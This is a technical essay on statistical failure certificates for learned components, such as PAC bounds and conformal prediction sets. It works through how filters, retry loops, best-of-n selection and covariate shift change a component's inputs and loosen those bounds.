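# Statistical certificates for learned components when a program changes their inputs

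## What does a statistical certificate for a learned component promise?

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Common examples are image classifiers, object detectors and models that estimate the distance to the car ahead. Engineers use learned components where nobody can write a correct rule, and for the same reason they can seldom prove that a component always gives the right answer. Instead, they test it and use the results to calculate a bound on how often it will fail. A statistical certificate is such a bound, stated for a specified distribution of inputs and level of confidence.

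The bound holds for inputs like those in the test. Inside a program, though, other code determines which inputs reach the component, and the program's actions can change what its sensors pick up next. The component may then receive a different mix of inputs, and its failure rate may be far above the certified bound.

### Two probabilities

Testers draw a component's test inputs from a distribution P, called the sampling distribution. A certificate bounds the component's failure probability on P by ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Here ε limits the fraction of future inputs from P that the component gets wrong, and δ limits the probability of drawing a test sample so unusually easy that the bound is false. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard name for guarantees of this form, "probably approximately correct", in which "probably" refers to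 δ and "approximately" to ε.

Suppose a team draws N images independently from P, runs an obstacle classifier on them and finds no error. If the true failure probability were θ, a run without errors would have probability (1 − θ)^N. At confidence 1 − δ, the team can rule out every θ for which this probability is below δ. The largest θ that survives solves (1 − θ)^N = δ, so the bound is

ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).

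With δ = 0.01 and N = 4,603, this gives ε = 0.1%, so 4,603 independent tests without a failure support the claim, at 99% confidence, that the classifier fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. For small ε the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/N, here 4.6/N, so making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many tests.

If some tests fail, the team can apply the same reasoning with the binomial distribution. For k failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest θ at which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. A single failure among the 4,603 tests raises ε from 0.1% to about 0.14%, and the team would need roughly 6,640 tests with one failure to get back to 0.1%. Even a classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the bound, has only about a one in ten chance of passing all 4,603 tests.

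The arithmetic holds only if the tests are independent. Consecutive frames of one video are nearly identical, so 4,600 of them do not count as 4,600 tests. The component must also stay fixed, so retraining it voids the certificate. Because ε is an average over P, a classifier that fails on every image of some rare kind can still satisfy the 0.1% bound if such images make up no more than 0.1% of P.

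Whole systems can have certificates too. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs a simulated vehicle or drone many times, counts the runs that satisfy a requirement, and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the count. In the paper's example, a regulator might require a car with automatic emergency braking to keep a minimum distance in at least a given percentage of cases, with a given confidence. The tool fixes the number of runs in advance, which avoids the errors that can arise when testers watch the results and decide when to stop. The resulting bound is sound for the simulated system, and the paper leaves the gap between simulation and road to later work.

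### Prediction sets

The other common kind of certificate comes from conformal prediction, a method that replaces a component's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a stated probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The user trains a model on one part of the labelled data and sets the rest aside as calibration data. For each of the n calibration examples, she computes a score that measures how badly the true answer fits the model, such as the error in metres for a distance estimator. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at rank (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new input, the prediction set consists of all answers whose score does not exceed the threshold.

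With 999 calibration examples and ε = 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 3 metres, every new prediction becomes an interval that extends 3 metres on either side of the estimate.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new example's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores (leaving ties aside), so it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives large sets, and a set that contains every possible answer satisfies the guarantee without being useful.

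The basic guarantee has only one probability because it averages over the calibration sample and the new input together, but a team that has calibrated once will want to know the coverage of its own threshold. For independent data, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true coverage of a given threshold follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − ε and variance ε(1 − ε)/(n + 2), when the scores have no ties and the rank needs no rounding. In the example with 999 calibration points, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, and about one calibration sample in fifty gives coverage below 88% instead of 90%. To get a certificate with both ε and δ, the team runs the method at a slightly stricter level, and the examples must then be independent, not just exchangeable. Park and colleagues get the same form of guarantee by choosing the threshold so that the Clopper–Pearson bound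 on the rate of misses stays below ε. Both methods give a certificate in the sense above, with "failure" meaning that the set misses the true answer.

Such sets can also pass through ordinary code. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) describes a program that runs an object detector on an image, keeps the people within 300 pixels of the left edge, and counts them. On the paper's sample image, the detector finds one such person, but there are two. The paper's version of the program computes with sets of possible detections and outputs the interval from 1 to 2, which contains the correct count. The guarantee covers images from the distribution that supplied the calibration data. The detector receives such images in this program because it runs first, and only code that runs before a component can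 change its input.

### The inputs at the call site

A call site is a place in a program where the code calls the component. The call-site distribution, Q, is the distribution of the inputs that the component receives there while the program runs. Three lines are enough to make Q differ from P:

```
frame = next(f for f in camera if is_dark(f))    # filter
label = classify(frame)                          # learned component
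if label == "obstacle": brake()                  # action
```

Suppose the testers drew their 4,603 images from all hours of the day, 1% of the images under P are dark, and the classifier fails on 5% of dark images and on no others. Its failure rate on P is 0.05%, below the certified 0.1%. At the call site every image is dark, so the failure rate is 5%, fifty times the certified bound. The certificate is still true of P, but the program's inputs don't follow P. The test sample contained only about 46 dark images, and 46 tests without a failure support a bound of only about 9.5%. The more strongly the filter concentrates the inputs, the further the failure rate can rise.

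Upstream code can compute a component's input as well as filter it. In the braking system of Vin and colleagues, the controller receives the median of three estimates of the distance to the car ahead, from a radar, a laser and a camera, rather than the true distance. The simulated radar sometimes overestimates the distance, more often when the car ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow. A learned controller that had passed its tests on exact distances would get inputs with these errors, and the errors would change whenever someone replaced a sensor or retrained the camera model, even though the controller itself stayed the same.

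Selection can also break the guarantee, even when every input comes from P unaltered. The most troublesome selection rules use the component's own output. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis by Jin and Candès of a drug-discovery dataset. Among the compounds whose prediction set contained only "active", more than 30% of the sets missed the true outcome, although the nominal miss rate was 1%. The 1% is an average over all compounds, so the misses can be concentrated in the small group that a chemist would follow up. A program that acts only on "obstacle", or only when the prediction set is small, selects in the same way. Jin and Ren, like Angelopoulos and colleagues, restore the guarantee for selected inputs by computing the threshold from only those calibration examples that the same rule would have picked. This requires a selection rule that the statistician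 can apply to the calibration data and that does not depend on the order of the examples.

The remaining cause is the agent's own actions. In the program above, braking changes the car's speed and position, and so changes the next frames. People nearby also react. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car and a pedestrian. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps the car outside a tube around it, whose radius comes from conformal prediction on recorded walks. Say the radius starts at a cautious 2 metres, and the recordings show that pedestrians stray less than that from their predicted paths. The engineers shrink the radius, and the car drives less cautiously. But the recorded pedestrians were crossing in front of a slow car, and people behave differently when the car accelerates.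 The recordings are no longer exchangeable with the new situation, so the guarantee no longer holds for the smaller radius. New recordings would give a new radius, which would change the car's driving again, a circularity the paper calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

### When the change is only covariate shift

Covariate shift is one of the milder of these changes. The distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of the correct answer given the input stays the same. Park and colleagues give the example of a car that trains on images from day and night and then drives only at night. Such a shift can still break a certificate. They found that prediction sets calibrated without accounting for the shift exceeded their error bound when the mix of images changed. But the chance that the component is wrong on any particular input is the same as before, and only the frequencies of the inputs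 differ, so the old test results still carry usable information about the new distribution.

Whether a filter causes only covariate shift depends on what information it uses. Write x for the component's input, y for the correct answer, and S for the event that the upstream code passes the input on. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(y | x, S) = Pr(y | x) · Pr(S | x, y) / Pr(S | x).

The left side equals Pr(y | x) exactly when, for a given x, the chance of being passed on does not depend on y. That is, the upstream code's choice must carry no information about the correct answer beyond what is in the component's input. The filter `is_dark` meets this condition because it decides from the same frame that the classifier receives. A filter that passes on frames at random also meets it.

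Suppose the program replaces `is_dark` with a check for a radar echo, which the classifier never receives. For a certain foggy image, an obstacle is present in 10% of cases under P, and the classifier outputs "clear". Suppose also that the radar gives an echo for 90% of obstacles and, falsely, for 5% of empty roads. Among the cases of this image that pass the radar check, an obstacle is present in two thirds, so the classifier's failure rate on the same image rises from 10% to 67%. Correcting for how often foggy images occur cannot fix this, because the check has changed how likely an obstacle is for a given image. Memory can have the same effect as an extra sensor. If the filter uses earlier frames and the classifier receives only the current one, the filter's choice may well carry information that the classifier lacks.

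A driving policy can break the condition without any filter. For example, a component might estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead at night from a single image that shows little besides two tail lamps. A lorry 25 metres away with lamps 2 metres apart produces the same picture as a small car 15 metres away with lamps 1.2 metres apart. If the engineers collected the test data with a policy that always follows at 25 metres, the picture nearly always comes from a lorry in that data, and 25 is the correct output. If a new policy then follows at 15 metres, the same picture mostly comes from a small car, but the component still outputs 25, dangerously overestimating the distance. The policy controls the distance that the component has to estimate, so its choice of following distance provides information about the answer that the image does not contain.

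### Guaranteed-safe AI

The value of a component's certificate inside a larger system matters to a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the programme by three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Verifiers are graded from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. One way to get such a bound is to split the proof about the whole system into obligations on its components and establish each separately. For a learned component, the available evidence is often a certificate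 from testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that empirical tests rely on the test inputs being sufficiently similar to those in deployment. For example, a car might drive a million miles without intervention, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, they advise developers to assume that the distribution will shift. Vin and colleagues make the dependence on the input distribution explicit in their rules for combining component results. Two requirements that each hold with probability 99.9%, at 99% confidence, give a joint bound of 99.8% at about 98% confidence, but only if the evidence is independent and both bounds apply to the same distribution over whole executions. A failure rate measured on a separate collection of test images does not meet the second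 condition until someone has related those images to the inputs the program passes to the component.

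## How much can a failure bound grow when the input distribution changes?

Suppose B is the set of inputs on which a component fails. The certificate guarantees that P(B) is at most ε, but the component's failure probability in the program is Q(B). Without a limit on how much Q differs from P, Q(B) could be 1. Statisticians measure this difference with several divergences. Each gives a formula, called a change-of-measure inequality, that turns a bound on P(B) into a bound on Q(B). When ε is small, these formulas give very different bounds.

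If the input does not determine the correct answer, B is a set of input–answer pairs, and P and Q are distributions over pairs. Under covariate shift, the density ratio w still depends only on the input, so the analysis is the same. Otherwise, the ratio must also include the change in the distribution of answers given the input. For example, the radar check makes "obstacle present" about 6.7 times as common for the foggy image in the previous section.

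Each bound on Q(B) below holds with the same confidence as the certificate, 1 − δ, because the bound increases with ε and is therefore true whenever the certificate is true. A team that estimates the divergence from data must add to δ the probability that its estimate is too low.

### Total variation and the maximum ratio

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between Q(A) and P(A) over all sets of inputs A. Since B is one of these sets,

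Q(B) ≤ ε + TV.

With ε = 0.1% and a distance of 0.01, the bound on Q(B) is 1.1%. If the team runs 4.6 million tests instead of 4,603 and finds no failures, ε falls to 10^-6, but the bound only falls to 1.0001% because more testing doesn't reduce the distance. An additive bound is useful only if the distance is about as small as ε.

The density ratio gives a bound that improves with testing. Let 1_B be 1 on failing inputs and 0 on all others. Then Q(B) is the average of w · 1_B under P, and if w never exceeds M,

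Q(B) ≤ M ε.

With M = 10, the bound is 1% for the first certificate and 0.001% for the second.

Cryptographers face the same problem. In their proofs, B is the event that an attacker succeeds, for example by forging a signature, and its probability must be tiny. *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*, by Bai, Langlois and colleagues, points out that a proof based on total variation needs a distance below the smallest success probability it must handle. The paper replaces this distance with a divergence built from ratios, and can then prove the same level of security for schemes with smaller parameters.

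A ratio may stay below M on nearly all inputs and exceed it on a few. Let s be the largest value of Q(A) − M · P(A) over all sets A. Then

Q(B) ≤ M ε + s,

which becomes the total variation bound at M = 1 and the ratio bound when s = 0. Differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record has little effect on the output of a program, is an inequality of this form. Barthe, Farina and colleagues (2016), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Programming*, built a type system that can prove it, and bounds on other divergences, from a program's code.

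### Averages of the ratio

Often nobody can bound w everywhere, but its average size is moderate. The χ² divergence is the mean of (w − 1)² under P. Since w has mean 1 under P,

Q(B) − P(B) = E_P[(w − 1)(1_B − P(B))].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the square root of χ² times the standard deviation of 1_B. This gives, for ε up to one half,

Q(B) ≤ ε + √(χ² ε(1 − ε)).

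The Rényi divergence uses higher powers of the ratio. For an order α > 1, it is D = ln(E_P[w^α])/(α − 1). Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, splits the average of w · 1_B into the factors (E_P[w^α])^(1/α) and P(B)^((α−1)/α). Substituting D gives

Q(B) ≤ (e^D ε)^((α−1)/α).

*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses this inequality to bound a predictor's loss on a new domain. At order 2 the exponent is one half, so the bound shrinks only with the square root of ε. As the order grows, the exponent approaches 1 and e^D approaches the maximum ratio M, so the bound approaches M ε. Low orders give loose bounds when the shift is small. Even if Q equals P, so that D = 0, the order-2 bound at ε = 0.1% is 3.2%.

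The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean of ln w under Q, and it is the limit of the Rényi divergence as α falls to 1. In that limit the exponent above goes to zero and the formula is worthless, so the KL bound needs another argument. Suppose an observer sees only whether the component failed, and not the input itself. Discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, a fact known as the data processing inequality. The divergence between two biased coins, one that shows "failure" with probability q = Q(B) and one with probability ε, is therefore at most the divergence K between Q and P (if P(B) is below ε, the bound only gets smaller):

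q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K.

The bound on Q(B) is the largest q that satisfies this inequality, and a few steps of bisection find it. For ε = 0.1% and K = 0.1 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), the bound is 3.7%. A common shortcut, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the total variation distance by √(K/2). Adding that to ε gives a much looser bound of 22.5%.

| Limit on the shift | Bound on Q(B) | At ε = 0.1% | At ε = 10^-6 |
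|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | ε + TV | 1.1% | 1.0001% |
| Maximum ratio 10 | M ε | 1% | 0.001% |
| χ² = 1 | ε + √(χ² ε(1 − ε)) | 3.3% | 0.10% |
| Rényi, order 2, e^D = 2 | √(e^D ε) | 4.5% | 0.14% |
| KL = 0.1 nats | largest q | 3.7% | 1.2% |

At ε = 0.1%, all five bounds lie between 1% and 5%. At ε = 10^-6, they differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Suppose Q(B) must be at most 0.1%. Under a maximum ratio of 10, the component needs a certificate of 0.01%, which takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Under χ² = 1, it needs about 4.6 million such tests. Under a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, ε would have to be about 10^-47, and under a total variation of 0.01, no certificate is good enough.

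In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study how the probability of a rare event B changes with a model's parameters. The standard variance bound on the relative change grows like 1/√P(B), and they call this bound "rather useless" for rare events.

### The worst distribution

Suppose P(B) is exactly ε. We can construct the worst Q by making every failing input r times as likely as under P and multiplying the probability of every other input by (1 − rε)/(1 − ε), so that the total stays 1. Then Q(B) = rε. Relative frequencies within B and within its complement stay the same, so P and Q differ only in how often failures occur. By the data processing inequality, no distribution that gives B the same probability has a smaller divergence from P. Raising r until the divergence reaches its permitted limit therefore gives the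 largest possible Q(B).

For total variation, the maximum ratio, χ² and KL, this largest value equals the bound, so all four bounds are tight. At ε = 0.1%, with the limits in the table, failures can be up to 11, 10, 33 and 37 times as common under Q, respectively. Nobody can improve these bounds without knowing more about B or Q.

The Rényi bound is slightly loose because Hölder's inequality does not account for the divergence contributed by inputs outside the error set. At order 2, e^D equals 1 + χ², so the table's rows for χ² = 1 and e^D = 2 place the same limit on the shift. The exact answer for both is 3.3%, while the Rényi bound gives 4.5%. Mansour and colleagues construct a distribution with a constant ratio on the error set, as above, and reach 3.2% for these values. They call their bound almost tight, and the gap between it and their construction closes as the divergence grows.

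An upstream filter would produce this worst Q only if it picked out the component's mistakes and treated all other inputs alike. The filter `is_dark` from the previous section does this only partly. All the failures are in dark images, but 95% of dark images cause no failure.

### Comparing the bounds on one shift

The limits in the table are hard to compare because they measure shift differently. A total variation of 0.01 is not the same amount of shift as a maximum ratio of 10. For a fairer comparison, we can compute every divergence for the same known shift. We use two example shifts, both with a certificate of ε = 0.1%. In the first, the filter `is_dark` keeps 1% of the images, so w is 100 on dark images and 0 on all others. In the second, the component's only input is a brightness reading that follows a normal distribution, and a new lens raises every reading by half a standard deviation.

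| Bound on Q(B) from | Filter that keeps 1% | Half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 99.1% | 19.8% |
| KL | 75% | 4.4% |
| χ² | 31.5% | 1.8% |
| Rényi, best order | 10% | 0.57% |
| Maximum ratio | 10% | none |
| Largest Q(B) possible | 10% | 0.48% |

The last row gives the failure rate when the failing inputs lie where the ratio w is largest. For the filter, the ratio bound equals this value. For the lens, w has no maximum because it keeps growing as the readings get brighter. Bai and colleagues show the same thing with shifted normal distributions, for which the maximum ratio is infinite but the Rényi divergence at any finite order stays moderate.

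The order is a free parameter, and Dupuis and colleagues choose the value that gives the smallest bound. For the lens, the best order is about 7.4. At ε = 10^-6 it rises to 10.5 and the bound is 0.0012%, compared with a largest possible value of about 0.001%, so the bound shrinks almost in proportion to ε. The mixed bound is even tighter at ε = 0.1%. With M = 5, s is about 0.02% and the total is 0.52%. All these bounds are valid, so an engineer who knows the shift exactly should try several and keep the smallest.

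### Inputs that the tests could not contain

All the ratio-based bounds assume that P can produce every input that Q produces. Suppose 1% of the inputs at the call site show snow, but the testers drew their images from a place where it never snows. Then P gives snowy images probability zero, so the ratio is infinite, and so are the χ², Rényi and KL divergences. Tests on inputs from P provide no evidence about snowy images. Two classifiers that differ only on snow will get identical results on every such test, though one may handle every snowy image correctly and the other none.

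The engineer can still bound the remaining inputs and count the new ones as failures. If A is the set of inputs that P never produces, and the ratio is at most M elsewhere, then

Q(B) ≤ Q(A) + M ε.

With 1% snow, M = 10 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 1% + 10 × 0.1% = 2%. Because total variation includes all of Q(A), it also stays finite, but it can never give a bound below Q(A).

For images, the condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose one pixel of the camera gets stuck at zero, and sensor noise kept that pixel above zero in every test image. P then never produces any of the new images, so the total variation distance is 1 and none of the bounds so far is informative. A change to one pixel among millions may well leave the classifier's answers unchanged, but divergences don't account for how close new inputs are to old ones.

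### Distances that depend on the classifiers

Research on domain adaptation, which trains a classifier in one setting for use in another, avoids this by comparing P and Q only on sets that matter for classification. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) start with a bound based on total variation distance. They then replace it because the distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it considers every measurable set, including sets on which no classifier of the kind in use would make its errors.

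Their replacement uses the hypothesis class H, the collection of classifiers that training could have produced. For two classifiers h and h′ in H, compare how often they disagree under P and under Q. The largest difference over all such pairs is the discrepancy, d (half the quantity that Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence). Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q, and call that sum λ. To bound the error of h under Q, add the error of h* under Q to the rate at which h and h* disagree under Q. Moving from Q to P changes the rate of disagreement by at most d, and under P it is at most the sum of the two error rates. So

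error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + d + λ.

If no classifier in H reacts to the stuck pixel, d is zero even though the total variation distance is 1. The engineers can also estimate d from unlabelled inputs. Like every additive bound, though, this one is of little use for a component with a very low failure rate unless d and λ are both near ε. The estimate of d also needs an allowance for sampling error, which in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of only 10 and 99% confidence, reducing this allowance to 0.1% takes about 7.6 billion unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

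The term λ is harder to measure, because doing so requires correct answers for inputs from Q. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that it cannot be dropped from the bound. In one example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier in H answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The training distribution is spread evenly over the odd multiples of a small number ξ, where the correct answer is always 0. The new distribution is spread evenly over the even multiples, where the correct answer is always 1. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no number occurs in both distributions. The two sets of points alternate at spacing ξ, so the discrepancy is at most about ξ. Yet a threshold classifier that makes no error on the training distribution is wrong on at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the new one.

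Their theorems show that, without labelled examples from the new distribution, no learning algorithm can guarantee success if it assumes only covariate shift and a small discrepancy, or only covariate shift and a small λ. The example also applies to certification, since the classifier would pass every test on P and fail almost always on Q. The ratio bounds give no false assurance here, because the ratio is infinite. Giving every missing point a tiny probability under P would make the ratio finite, but so large that the bound would exceed 1. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

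Someone certifying a component has an advantage over a learner because the classifier is already fixed. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) compare this classifier with the functions that might be the true labelling, instead of comparing all pairs in H. They show that computing the full discrepancy is hard in general, and give efficient tests for this localised version. The test uses unlabelled inputs from Q and either accepts or rejects. If it accepts, the localised discrepancy is small with high probability. It works for simple classes, such as regions bounded by a few flat surfaces when the training inputs follow a normal distribution. An image classifier is far more complicated, and the method still assumes that the true labelling is one of the candidates.

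### Prediction sets with a margin for shift

Conformal prediction can build a change-of-measure bound into its threshold. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold so that the prediction sets keep their coverage on every distribution within a given divergence of the calibration distribution (a divergence ball). The worst case reduces to the same coin flip, where a failure is a prediction set that misses the true answer. A limit on the shift of input–answer pairs also limits the shift of the scores, again by data processing.

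In the previous section, the distance estimator had a permitted miss rate of 10%, and its threshold was the 900th of 999 scores. To allow for χ² = 0.1, the team must find a lower miss rate e for which e + √(0.1 · e(1 − e)) is at most 10%. The largest such rate is 3.9%, which, after rounding to whole ranks, moves the threshold to the 962nd score. For χ² = 1, the threshold is the 992nd score. Above a χ² of about 9.8, even the largest of the 999 scores is too small, and the guarantee holds only if the set contains every possible answer. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the method to the trajectories of a running system and describes the same constraint between the amount of data, the failure probability and the size of the shift.

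If the shift is measured in total variation distance, coverage of β on the calibration distribution guarantees coverage of at least β − r on any distribution within distance r. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this bound in robust conformal prediction for safe planning. For example, keeping 90% coverage under a shift of 0.02 requires 92% coverage on the calibration distribution. With 999 calibration scores, the threshold is then the 920th smallest score instead of the 900th.

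Other recent work measures how far the scores move, so it can handle the stuck pixel. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows every score to move by a small amount and a small fraction of the scores to change arbitrarily. If the scores move by up to 0.2 metres and 2% of them may change arbitrarily, the team takes the 920th score to allow for the 2%, then adds 0.2 metres. The small movements widen the intervals without reducing coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. It bounds the average loss of coverage, taken over all nominal coverage levels, by this distance times the highest density of the calibration scores. Because the bound is on an average, it gives little assurance about the 99.9% level in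 particular.

All these methods need a radius for the ball, and the guarantee is void if the true shift is larger. Shifts large enough to matter occur even when people try to avoid them. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks using the original procedures, and the error rates of published classifiers rose by 50% to 100%. In their own trials on nine regression datasets, mild reweighting of the test inputs often pushed the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals below 95%. They propose a way to estimate a plausible radius from existing data, but describe it as heuristic, since no one can rule out a new kind of shift from old data. Less guesswork is needed when the shift comes from a known filter. If `is_dark` keeps 1% of the images that P produces, the maximum ratio is 100, whatever the images look like.

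## Which program constructs change a component's inputs, and by how much?

An engineer can calculate the maximum ratio for `is_dark` from the code and the share of images that pass. Several other common constructs also have ratios that can be worked out without a model of the images. The table lists them for a certificate of ε = 0.1%, assuming that the program starts from independent draws from P. It gives how often a call fails and how often a run includes a failed call, because the two can differ greatly.

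| Construct | Maximum ratio | Calls that fail, at most | Runs with a failed call, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch that accepts 2% of inputs | 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Retry until the same filter accepts | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| The same retry loop, 10 tries at most | 50 | 5% | 0.91% |
| Pick one of 100 draws by any rule | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Search over all inputs | none | no bound | no bound |
| Preprocessing, tests on raw inputs | often none | often no bound | often no bound |
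| Preprocessing, tests preprocessed too | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

### Branches and retry loops

A branch reads one frame and may skip the call. A retry loop reads frames until one passes:

```
frame = camera.read()                            # branch
if accept(frame): label = classify(frame)

frame = camera.read()                            # retry loop
while not accept(frame): frame = camera.read()
label = classify(frame)
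```

Suppose `accept` passes 2% of frames under P. In both programs, accepted frames are 1/0.02 = 50 times as common at the call site as under P, and rejected frames never reach it, so up to 50 × 0.1% = 5% of calls can fail. With the branch, a run includes a failure only if its one frame passes the check and makes the classifier fail. The probability of this is at most 0.1%, the bound for a frame drawn from P. The loop calls the classifier in every run, so up to 5% of runs can include a failure.

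Over 100,000 runs, the branch reads one frame per run and makes about 2,000 calls, of which about 100 can fail. The loop reads fifty frames per run on average, or five million in total, and makes 100,000 calls, of which about 5,000 can fail. The certificate limits failures per frame, and in both cases there is at most about one failure per thousand frames read.

When a learned component runs inside a branch, its error rate over all inputs and its error rate over the inputs that reach the branch can both matter. Suppose a hospital program sends 2% of scans to a learned classifier and the rest to a radiologist. The classifier's mistakes affect at most one in a thousand of all patients, but they may affect one in twenty of the patients whose scans it handles.

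Neither figure relies on covariate shift. For any event S that triggers the call,

Pr(failure | S) = Pr(failure and S) / Pr(S) ≤ ε / Pr(S).

The event may depend on another sensor or on the component's own output. The radar check in the first section changed the failure rate on a single foggy image by a factor of 6.7. The radar gives an echo in 13.5% of those cases, so the factor could not have exceeded 1/0.135, or 7.4.

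The bound can be close to a real network's actual error rate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) analyses an aircraft taxiing system that uses TaxiNet, a perception network from Boeing. The network's heading estimates are correct on 91.25% of images in a bright dataset but only 53.87% in a dark one, so it would be wrong 27.4% of the time on an equal mixture of the two. A branch that calls the network only on dark images has a ratio of 2, which gives a bound of 54.9%, compared with an actual error rate of 46.1% on those images.

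The engineer needs a lower limit on the acceptance rate to use the bound. If 200 of 10,000 independent unlabelled frames pass, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of 1.7% with 99% confidence. The bound on failed calls then rises from 5% to 5.9%, and the overall confidence falls from 99% to 98%.

Limiting the number of tries reduces the loop's risk per run. The program finds an accepted frame within m tries with probability 1 − 0.98^m, which is 18% for m = 10. Up to 5% of the resulting calls can fail, so the risk per run is at most 0.91%.

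The figures for the loop hold only for independent draws, and consecutive video frames are not independent. Suppose a car spends 2% of its time in tunnels, each tunnel lasts 50 frames, and the classifier fails only on the first frame of each tunnel, while the camera adjusts to the dark. Those frames make up 0.04% of the total, well within the certificate. But a loop that waits for a dark frame will stop at the first frame of the next tunnel whenever it starts outside one, so it fails in about 98% of runs. With a limit of m tries, the risk is at most mε even for dependent frames, as long as each frame on its own follows P, because the loop can fail only if the classifier fails on at least one of the m frames.

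The same kind of loop appears when an agent redraws its actions until a check accepts one. When a program calls a component repeatedly in one run, earlier outputs can also change later inputs.

### Picking one of many candidates

Many programs generate several candidates and keep one. Suppose a robot generates n random grasps, a learned model scores them, and the robot uses the grasp with the highest score. The chosen grasp can belong to a set A only if at least one of the n candidates does, so

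Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^n ≤ n P(A).

The ratio is therefore at most n, whatever rule the program uses and whatever information the rule uses. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the middle expression gives 9.5%. If the candidates depend on one another, the bound is nε, which is 10% here.

The robot can reach this bound. Suppose the model gives its highest scores to 0.1% of grasps, all of which would drop the object. In 9.5% of runs, at least one of these is among the 100 candidates, and the robot picks one because the model overrates it. If the robot instead chose by a rule unrelated to the model's errors, the failure rate would stay at 0.1%.

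If no scores tie, picking the highest-scoring of n candidates gives each candidate a ratio of n F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of candidates under P with lower scores. For n = 100, the chosen grasp comes from the top 5% of scores in 99.4% of runs, but a test on 4,603 random grasps includes only about 230 from that range.

Developers of language models call this construct best-of-n. The model generates n responses, and the program keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the KL divergence between the selected responses and ordinary ones by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. If 0.1% of ordinary responses are harmful, a limit of 3.6 nats alone would allow 62% of the selected ones to be harmful. The direct argument limits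 this to 9.5%, and the paper's bound on the Rényi divergence of order 2 limits it to 22%. As the order grows, the paper's bound approaches ln n, which corresponds to a maximum ratio of n.

The limit can be tighter for an individual response. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds the KL divergence using the factor (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, where p is the response's ordinary probability. No selection rule can increase that probability by more than this factor. The factor is close to n for rare responses, but it is about 63 when p = 1% and n = 100.

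A less strict rule changes the distribution less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a soft version in which a parameter β controls how strongly the program favours high scores. At β = 0 the result is an ordinary draw. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the program picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(β · score). The ratio is largest for a candidate with score 1 whose rivals all score 0, so it can't exceed n e^β / (e^β + n − 1). For n = 100 and β = 2 this limit is 6.9, which reduces the failure bound from 9.5% to 0.69%.

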